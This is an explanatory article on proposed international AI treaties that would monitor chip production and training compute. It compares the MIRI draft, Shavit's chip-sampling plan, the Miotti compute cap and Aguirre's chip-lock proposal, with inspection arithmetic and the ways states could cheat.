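# Draft International AI Agreements That Would Monitor Chip Production

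## How AI chips are made and what a treaty could watch

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Companies do both in data centres that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A small number of firms manufacture nearly all of these chips.

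Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties, and ways to verify them, that would put AI chip production under international supervision, but no such treaty is in force. Depending on the draft, states would report how many chips their plants make, admit inspectors, record where each chip goes or accept a limit on output. Most of the drafters want to control chips in order to slow or stop the development of AI systems they consider dangerous. Several model their proposals on nuclear safeguards, particularly the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear plants.

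*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most complete draft texts. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers argue that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The MIRI draft defines its technical terms precisely enough for other proposals to use them.

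### From design file to data centre

A typical Nvidia chip passes through several companies. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia controls the architecture, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may fabricate the processor, one of three companies supplies the memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron assemble the final system.

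A chip's design is a file that engineers create with specialised software. A treaty body could keep a register of approved designs, listing the speed and memory of each, although inspectors would have no chips to count at this stage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of measures for restricting AI development, includes inspections to confirm that a plant makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would need a register to check the plant's designs against.

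A fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, prints a chip's design many times on each wafer. Each copy is called a die. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced node, though the number no longer corresponds to any one dimension on the chip. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre node, according to Scher and colleagues. An inspector at a fab could count the blank wafers that arrive, the finished wafers that leave and the lithography machines that print the patterns.

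Wafer counts alone do not give the number of AI chips, because the same production lines also make phone processors. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They concede in the same commentary that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do. Both points can hold if inspectors see the design records or take samples apart, so how easily they can identify AI chips depends on how much access the fab grants.

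Inspectors would also need to know the yield, the share of dies that work. If a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 80% of the dies work, it has 48,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 70%, its records show only 42,000, and 6,000 working dies go unrecorded. Counting the scrap as well as the output would expose the difference, but it would make the inspection more intrusive.

Memory is made separately from the processor. Most data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), several memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, explains that a chip with more HBM can hold more of a model without splitting it across several chips. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, carries 80 gigabytes. Inspectors can count the finished stacks. Each type of AI chip needs a fixed number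 of them, so shipments from memory plants give a second estimate of how many AI chips somebody is building, independent of the processor fab's figures.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working chip, and TSMC's CoWoS is the dominant method. An inspector could compare the processor dies and memory stacks that enter a packaging plant with the packages and scrap that leave it. The counts will not match one for one, because some chips contain several processor dies and assembly ruins a few parts at every stage. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from manufacturing such chips, also has to account for these losses. It starts from "known-good" dies, then adjusts for losses in the sub-assemblies and again for losses in the whole package. An inspector reconciling the records of two plants would need the same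 loss rates, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets.

Manufacturers test dies before packaging and complete chips afterward. The final test is a convenient point to register chips because each chip's serial number and measured performance can go into one record. Rejected chips need an entry too, because under the MIRI draft a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty body has certified its destruction.

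Server makers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell among these companies. Inspectors could check the serial numbers in each server against the test records and delivery papers. At the data centre, they could count the installed chips and compare the total with the site's declared inventory. They could also compare the building's electricity use with that inventory.

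Not every AI chip is made this way. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a processor that Cerebras, a US company, makes from an entire wafer, with 46,225 square millimetres of silicon and 44 gigabytes of memory on the processor itself. A scheme that tracked AI chips through HBM could miss it. This exception now matters because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028.

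### Units, and the case for counting hardware

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip.

Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s when the chip works with 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100:

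TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The multiplication keeps the score roughly constant when a chip switches to shorter numbers and does more operations per second on them.

A treaty that counted only chips could understate growth in computing capacity. Google gets its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined capacity had doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

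The time a training run takes equals its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of its chips. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

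Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on this arithmetic. They argue that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) takes thousands of them. This holds for the largest runs, since at the same speed a run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days needs about 13,000 H100s. A model somewhat behind the frontier needs far fewer chips. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and on the same assumptions about 390 H100s could train it in 90 days. At their 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost about $12 million.

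Software is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chip production. Anyone can copy a finished model, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already published. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the drafters use the amount of computation as a proxy. Chip plants, by contrast, are large and slow to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international panel of experts, estimates that building one takes three to five years.

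A treaty could monitor data centres without monitoring chip plants. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that might be enough for domestic regulation, where the parties are less hostile. Between rival states they prefer to track chips from production, because a government could build a secret data centre or spread one training run over several sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), but might miss smaller ones.

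Monitoring production does nothing about chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the tool appeared. However, older chips quickly become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if that rate continued, each year's sales would exceed those of all earlier years combined. A more serious worry is that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. As the number of chips needed to pose a danger falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to stop working first, while tracking newly made chips stays workable for longer.

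### Four kinds of rule

People often use "monitoring chip production" for four different duties.

A declaration rule requires states or companies to report what their plants make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Fab inspections belong with this rule because they test whether the declared numbers are true.

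Rules for tracking where each chip is and who holds it usually rely on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of each chip's holders from fab to data centre. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, so every company in the chain has a reason to check the next one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares possible institutions, suggests random audits of the record instead of checking every chip. A data centre able to train a frontier model needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal that some had been diverted to it.

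A production cap limits how many AI chips plants worldwide, or in one country, may produce in a year. It differs from a compute cap, which limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. A state could comply with either cap while violating the other.

The last duty applies after chips are installed. Inspectors would check what the chips are doing, for instance whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. The MIRI draft lists on-site staff, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to see whether the results match.

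A state can follow three of these rules and break the fourth. A country with a cap of 200,000 chips would break only the cap if it made 300,000, declared them all, delivered every one to a registered data centre and used them only for permitted work. If it instead made 150,000 chips and trained a prohibited model on them, its production records would show no violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two would cap production and three would require fab inspections. Six would track chip production, seven would keep a register of chip locations, and seven would place inspectors on site to verify what chips are doing.

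As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires any of the four for AI chips. The United States and nine partners signed the newest multilateral text, the San Francisco Declaration, in November. It promises joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same month, and the AI commitment that the US Treasury Secretary announced afterwards concerned human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

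Location tracking has come closest to being required by law, though only in the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress was still considering location-tracking legislation on 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, a condition the company sets itself and can withdraw.

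## Yonadav Shavit's 2023 plan to track AI chips and sample them

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) describes how a government or an international body could check that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.) The plan would track data-centre AI chips from the fab to their owners, add software that logs what each chip has been doing, and send inspectors to check a random sample of the chips. It would not limit how many chips anyone makes. Several later proposals for tracking AI chips cite the paper.

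The plan is meant to work against a chip owner who would break the rules only if they could still appear compliant. That owner might be a company or a state with skilled hackers. The rules could cover the total computation in a training run, the training data, or the finished model's scores on agreed tests. The plan excludes consumer graphics cards because Shavit thought it unethical to police people's own computers.

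### What each chip records

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds a portion of them in its HBM. Under Shavit's plan, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the weights then in memory. His calculations assume one copy every ten days on average. The owner would keep the copy, while the chip would keep only a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce. If the owner later gave inspectors different weights, the hash would not match.

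The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. Owners must also be unable to replace the firmware, so chipmakers would sign only versions that do the logging, and the chips would run only signed versions. Nvidia had already used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. He would exempt some chips from logging until someone found one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that an owner lets inspectors monitor, which is a large concession in a scheme meant to catch states that cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that software can now identify AI training with 95% accuracy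 from signals such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

### What the data centre must prove

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a fragment of a model's weights alone. Owners would therefore keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and periodic checkpoints of the whole model. When inspectors find a hash on a sampled chip, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Inspectors then rerun a few short stretches of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. They cannot expect an exact match, because small hardware errors make even identical runs produce slightly different weights.

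The reruns take place on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. The owner hands over only hashes at first and loads the real data and weights into the cluster later, so the inspectors never see the data or weights themselves.

An owner might still forge a transcript. Shavit started from "proof of learning", a method for showing that someone trained a given model, which researchers had already found ways to fool. His version has to withstand a stronger adversary, who knows the true transcript and would spend more on hiding it than the original run cost. He defined this requirement formally but left a secure method to future work.

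Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took up the problem four months later in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method requires the developer to commit to the random seed before training. It also uses the fact that models temporarily overfit recently seen data, which helps to show whether a given item was in the training data. In their experiments, the method caught every known attack on proof of learning. New attacks may still succeed, and in 2026 Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools.

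### Who registers the chips, and when

Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit wanted an international consortium of governments to oversee the supply chain and support a directory of AI chips and their owners. The consortium would act on behalf of all its members, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

The plan would start counting chips at the fabs. Shavit thought it might be fairly easy to work out how many advanced chips the world makes, because fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. The consortium would monitor their production lines, for example with continuous video of key machines. Governments would learn of new fabs by tracking sales of lithography equipment.

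Fabs send their wafers on to be cut and packaged, and more companies can do this than can make wafers. Shavit would therefore start the chain of custody with the wafers and dies, and make every transfer secure and verifiable. Each chip enters the directory when it reaches its final owner, and its unique identifier is recorded with the owner's name. Shavit does not specify who makes the entry, but he expects data-centre operators, the main buyers, to track and report later transfers. The directory must also record damaged chips, and an owner who reported losing a large number could face an investigation. He would exempt individuals who buy a few data-centre chips, as long as such buyers remain a small fraction of the market.

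Later proposals would register chips earlier than Shavit's plan does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests putting a physical identifier on each chip during production and making producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. It also raises the question of whose privacy a register might infringe, and suggests covering only certain chips or large volumes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would register chips and their declared use at the point of manufacture. If chips disappear on the way to a buyer, an early register shows which ones are missing. Shavit's plan relies on counts of wafers and dies before delivery, and a fab could hide a shortfall by reporting a false yield.

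Shavit refers to a companion study, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), for what fabs must report. The study describes a hypothetical agreement under which states would report the existence, location, technical specifications and identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips, and would also report the machines that make the chips. Baker presents this as a demonstration that such a system could work and says he is not recommending it as policy.

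Shavit then considers ways of cheating and how to detect them. A fab might declare its machines but understate its output, which inspectors could detect by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, checking purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the exits. To find undeclared machines inside a known fab, they would search the building and compare it with its declared floor plan. To find a secret fab, governments would use satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site).

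The idea of monitoring a fab's exits comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union posted monitors outside missile assembly plants in each other's territory to check outgoing loads without entering the plant. Chips would be harder to monitor this way, because the missile monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, while a case of finished dies fits in a car. Baker's cost estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he accepts that costs could otherwise be much higher. Researchers studied fab inspection more closely in 2024 and 2025.

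### How many chips inspectors would test

Suppose that an owner has used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run. A chip drawn at random has a 99% chance of being innocent. If inspectors test 300 chips, the chance that every one is innocent is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one misused chip is therefore:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

It makes almost no difference whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 30 million, as long as the misused share is 1%. If the share falls to 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 tests for the same result. In general, the number of tests is

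n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where p is the chance of detection that inspectors want and q is the chance that one randomly drawn chip provides evidence. In the example q is simply 0.01. Shavit calculates it as:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. The run needs at least H / (a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The part in brackets is the chance that a chip used in the run has logged its weights at least once in an inspection period of m days, if it logs them an average of f times a day. If a chip logs its weights once every ten days on average and inspection periods last 30 days, that chance is 95%.

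One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which he projected for a model with 280 billion weights. An owner with 100,000 H100s who spread this run over a year would need about 314 of them, or 0.314%. Multiplying by 95% gives a q of 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need 771 tests over the year, or about 64 a month. His figures for other runs, at the same chance of detection, are:

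| Training run | Size (FLOP) | Tests a year from 100,000 H100s | Tests a year from 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors can sample more times before the run ends. Shavit found that even making a run 100 times as long this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance.

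Splitting a training run among several companies is a better way to cheat, because misused chips may be a tiny share of those at any one company that inspectors audit. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single stock, which takes far more tests. His guarantee also applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because weights copied before a run reaches the limit aren't evidence of a violation. A government could compensate by setting the limit at half the size of the smallest run it wants to detect.

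Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to test roughly 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors if each tested 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Nobody had tried inspecting AI chips at that rate, and Shavit listed practice inspections among the next steps.

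The estimate still looks fairly reasonable. The number of tests grows with the world's total computing capacity, which Shavit assumed to be equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's count, dated 8 January 2026, was more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, to 45 million, about 350 inspectors would be needed under Shavit's formula.

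Lowering the training limit changes the result much more. With 45 million H100-equivalents and the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 3.4 million tests a year and 3,400 inspectors, twelve times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. Sampling therefore needs far fewer tests and inspectors for rules on the largest runs than for the strict limits that some drafters want.

Baker used a simpler form of the formula and assumed a far larger stock, 2.5 billion chips. His scheme would still need only 58,000 to 580,000 tests a year, because he defined a serious violation as using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Ten thousand H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly 100 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. His scheme could therefore miss much smaller runs that a treaty might prohibit.

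### Which assumptions have held up

Later work supports Shavit's view that few plants make advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of fabs making cutting-edge AI chips below 20. Shavit's count, taken from a Wikipedia list, covered a wider range of plants, since most AI chips now come from five-nanometre production. Ansari warns that this concentration is weakening and may not last much longer than it takes to develop the on-chip tools.

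Shavit also assumed that data-centre operators buy most AI chips, and the evidence for this has become stronger. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner, but a chip register that began with those five companies would cover most of the known stock.

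State cooperation is much less certain. The plan works only while owners consent to inspection, although Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes worldwide political will comparable to what the US showed after the September 11 attacks.

The plan might fail even if states were willing to take part. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence services. A chip register would have the same weakness. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI chips.

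The assumption about secure hardware has held up worst. An H100 contains a secret key that can prove the chip's identity, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. More secure chips would take at least two years to develop. Ansari cites a longer estimate for on-chip controls, with 18 months to four years of development and then another four years before enough chips have them.

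Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the chips' protections, and relied on inspectors to find the damage. Ansari also recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds safeguards outside the chip, including taps on network traffic and whistleblower programmes.

The number of chips that Shavit's plan cannot monitor has also grown. In 2023 he counted hundreds of thousands already sold, many without the necessary security features, and no treaty has required manufacturers to add logging to the millions sold since.

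The register does not depend on any of this hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to show them those chips. By the same arithmetic, if 1% of the registered chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The checks would not reveal what the remaining chips have been computing.

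## Drafts that cap computation: the 2023 compute cap treaty and "Keep the Future Human"

Shavit designed a way to check limits on AI training and left governments to choose the limits. Two later proposals, the 2023 compute cap treaty and "Keep the Future Human", set specific caps on compute. Neither restricts how many AI chips companies may make. The treaty places no duties on chip makers, while "Keep the Future Human" would require them to build reporting and locking functions into their chips.

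Few of the proposals cap production. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a treaty based on a compute threshold.

### The 2023 treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a complete treaty text of 14 articles as a template for governments. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted it with Akash Wasil, taking some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban developing, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes.

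By Shavit's figures, GPT-3 falls below that line and PaLM falls above it. The treaty would therefore have outlawed models that already existed, and it makes no exception for them. The ban would be hard to enforce for any model whose weights the developer has published.

A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Between the two thresholds, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence no matter how little computation they use.

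Reaching either threshold takes little hardware. One H100 at full speed performs 10^21 operations in under 12 days, and about 130 of them reach 10^24 in 90 days. These figures use the chip's 16-bit speed, but the treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train with numbers shorter than 32 bits, and the treaty has no rule for converting between formats. If the parties converted by bit length, as US export rules do, the cap would allow 2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format.

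The treaty's parties would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the two thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A conference in Geneva would review the cap at least once a year. Until the agency existed, states would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state made any chips.

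### What the treaty requires for hardware

The treaty defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that someone could use to build an AI system above the Danger Threshold. It sets no minimum speed and no time limit. A chip with a tenth of an H100's speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in about four months, so a literal reading could include gaming graphics cards if the definition didn't say "powerful."

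States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of this hardware, but the treaty gives no number for "large". The reports must make it possible to fully verify the hardware at declared sites and to detect secret ones. A later protocol would set out how outside evaluators get into a country. Each state would also need a tested plan for stopping a training run before it crossed the cap or immediately afterwards.

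The draft treaty mentions chip production only in its preamble, where the parties express support for efforts to "safeguard the production and trade" of powerful AI hardware. No article makes this a duty, so chip makers would not have to count or mark their chips or report sales. The ban on transfers applies to AI systems, not chips.

Suppose chip makers have delivered 500,000 AI chips to a state, and the state reports 480,000 in its large data centres. The other 20,000 may be held lawfully by universities and small companies, or some may be in a secret facility. Inspectors would not know that 20,000 chips were missing from the reports, because nobody has to disclose how many were delivered. A violator would need only about 130 of them to train a prohibited model in 90 days. Those chips would draw about 130 kilowatts, too little for satellites to find the site reliably.

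### Aguirre's caps and the locks behind them

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies on chip makers to make a cap on computation work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but he wrote the essay in his own name. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence while leaving room for a large industry in less powerful AI.

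Aguirre proposes that no AI system use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, which was more than any developer had used by March 2025, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s. He considers caps at this level too blunt to stop human-level AI, and would use strict liability for developers and a licensing system for that purpose.

The total in "Keep the Future Human" covers every computation that could have affected a model's output. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. Otherwise developers could exceed the cap with one model and pass its abilities to another that appeared to comply. Failed experiments do not count if a person decided to discard them.

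To enforce the caps, Aguirre would use security features like those in modern phones. A chip would sign messages with its secret key and check that instructions come from an approved source, which he calls the "governor". By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but several parties could share the role, so that a chip would accept an instruction only if, say, three out of five had signed it. The governor could license a chip for a fixed amount of computation and shut it down by refusing to renew the licence. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips the chip may connect to.

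The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a signed reply arrives t seconds after the question, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within two thousandths of a second puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Several stations asking in turn could narrow this down.

### One chip under Aguirre's plan

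Aguirre would have the US government demand, within about a year, that every manufacturer of AI hardware that operates in the United States or does business with the US government build in the required functions. Firmware updates could add many of them to older chips. The manufacturers he has in mind appear to be companies such as Nvidia, since the requirements cover both the hardware and the software that drives it. If a US company designed a chip and TSMC made it in Taiwan, the US company would have to build in the functions. TSMC would not have to report how many chips it made.

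The next step is an agreement between the United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip plants. Each would hold its own manufacturers to requirements at least as strong as the American ones. Taiwan would have to take part for this to work, but China claims Taiwan as its territory and opposes letting it join international agreements as a country. Aguirre does not discuss this problem.

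Once the chip is ready for sale, export controls would limit deliveries to countries outside the agreement, but a buyer in a member country could receive it. Aguirre proposes no register of chips, so if that buyer secretly resold it abroad, no official record would show the sale. The governor might detect the resale from the chip's location, if the chip was still responding.

The company that runs the chip is its custodian. If the custodian connects the chip at high speed to a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, the cluster needs regular permission from the governor, who also receives data on its activity. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The equivalence depends on the numerical precision the chips use, and he leaves the details of measurement to a technical standard.

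Aguirre's exemption for smaller clusters fits his own cap of 10^27 FLOP, which a cluster just below the trigger would need about 32 years to reach. The same cluster would reach the Miotti treaty's cap in less than 12 days, so a government that wanted the stricter cap could not simply adopt Aguirre's trigger.

The custodian would report the total computation on its hardware to a national agency, which would also register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. After the international agreement, the custodian would send the same figures to a new body modelled on the IAEA. Eventually the chips themselves would send reports to that body, making it much harder for the custodian to lie.

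Regulators would also need the developer's accounts, because a chip's total does not show which model the computation was for. Aguirre proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and moving towards a cryptographic proof attached to each output, though the tools for this are still immature.

If somebody steals the chip, the governor can refuse to renew its licence, so the thief has to break the lock before using the chip in a large cluster. A working lock would make a stolen chip much less useful, whereas a register can only show that it is missing. Aguirre's plan has no procedure for chips that break or are scrapped, so a custodian could report a working chip as destroyed.

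### The argument for leaving production free

Aguirre wants to stop a few very large computations while allowing the rest. He expects that training and running smaller models will take huge numbers of specialised chips. A production cap would make those chips scarcer for every buyer, including the many who would never come near a training limit. It would also give chip companies and their host countries a stronger reason to oppose a treaty.

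He also thinks governments could enforce a compute cap with help from a handful of companies. Chip makers would send usage data, but inspectors would not see the models or the training data. He says AI hardware is a fairly small part of the business of most of these companies. Nvidia is the main exception he names, and its cooperation matters most. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the MIRI draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors.

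Scher and colleagues also start from the concentration of chip production in a few plants, but they reach the opposite policy and add production controls to a compute cap. If only a few plants can make the chips, inspectors can watch them, and a state would find it hard to build a secret replacement. Concentration makes both policies easier to enforce, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and send sensitive checks to a separate data centre that all sides had verified. This would avoid relying wholly on locks inside the chips, but it would not cover data centres that inspectors did not know about.

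### Chips that nobody has counted

That gap is the main objection to a compute cap on its own. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, identifies smuggling and lawful sales as two ways chips spread. If they spread far enough, no government could rule out large untracked stocks. Better methods for distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on one model, would let large runs continue on small untracked stocks. These methods would also weaken Aguirre's limits on connections, which depend on large models needing very fast links between chips during training.

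The strength of the objection depends on the cap:

| | Miotti treaty | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | about 130 | about 130,000 |
| Share of a world stock of 15 million | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 115 |
| Duty on chip makers | none | build in reporting and locks |
| Limit on chip production | none | none |

No realistic accounting system would notice the loss of one chip in 115,000. Losing one in 115 would be easier to notice, but a loss that large may already have happened. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth between $5 billion and $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. It gave the estimate while endorsing the Chip Security Act, so it had a reason to stress the scale of smuggling. If the estimate is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, they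 could together reach Aguirre's cap in about three months. They would all have to be connected first, which is unlikely for chips scattered among many buyers.

Aguirre would answer that locking chips matters more than counting them. He argues that current chips already have the features needed for a first version of the locks, and cites Apple's remote locking of stolen devices as a precedent. However, existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, which have far more resources than phone thieves. The locks also do little about older chips that never receive the update, and an owner who intends to cheat can keep those chips offline.

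The problem gets worse as training requires less computation. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, a developer in 2028 could match the results of a 10^27 FLOP run from 2025 with about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Over 90 days, that would take some 8,000 H100s instead of 130,000. An agency could lower the cap, but each reduction would make a smaller hidden stock of chips dangerous. Aguirre accepts that a compute cap would not stay useful for long on such a trend.

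*The Closing Window* adds that nobody knows how much spread would be too much and that spread is irreversible, so it recommends acting early. This is a good reason to start recording chips now, but it doesn't by itself show that governments should limit how many chips companies make.

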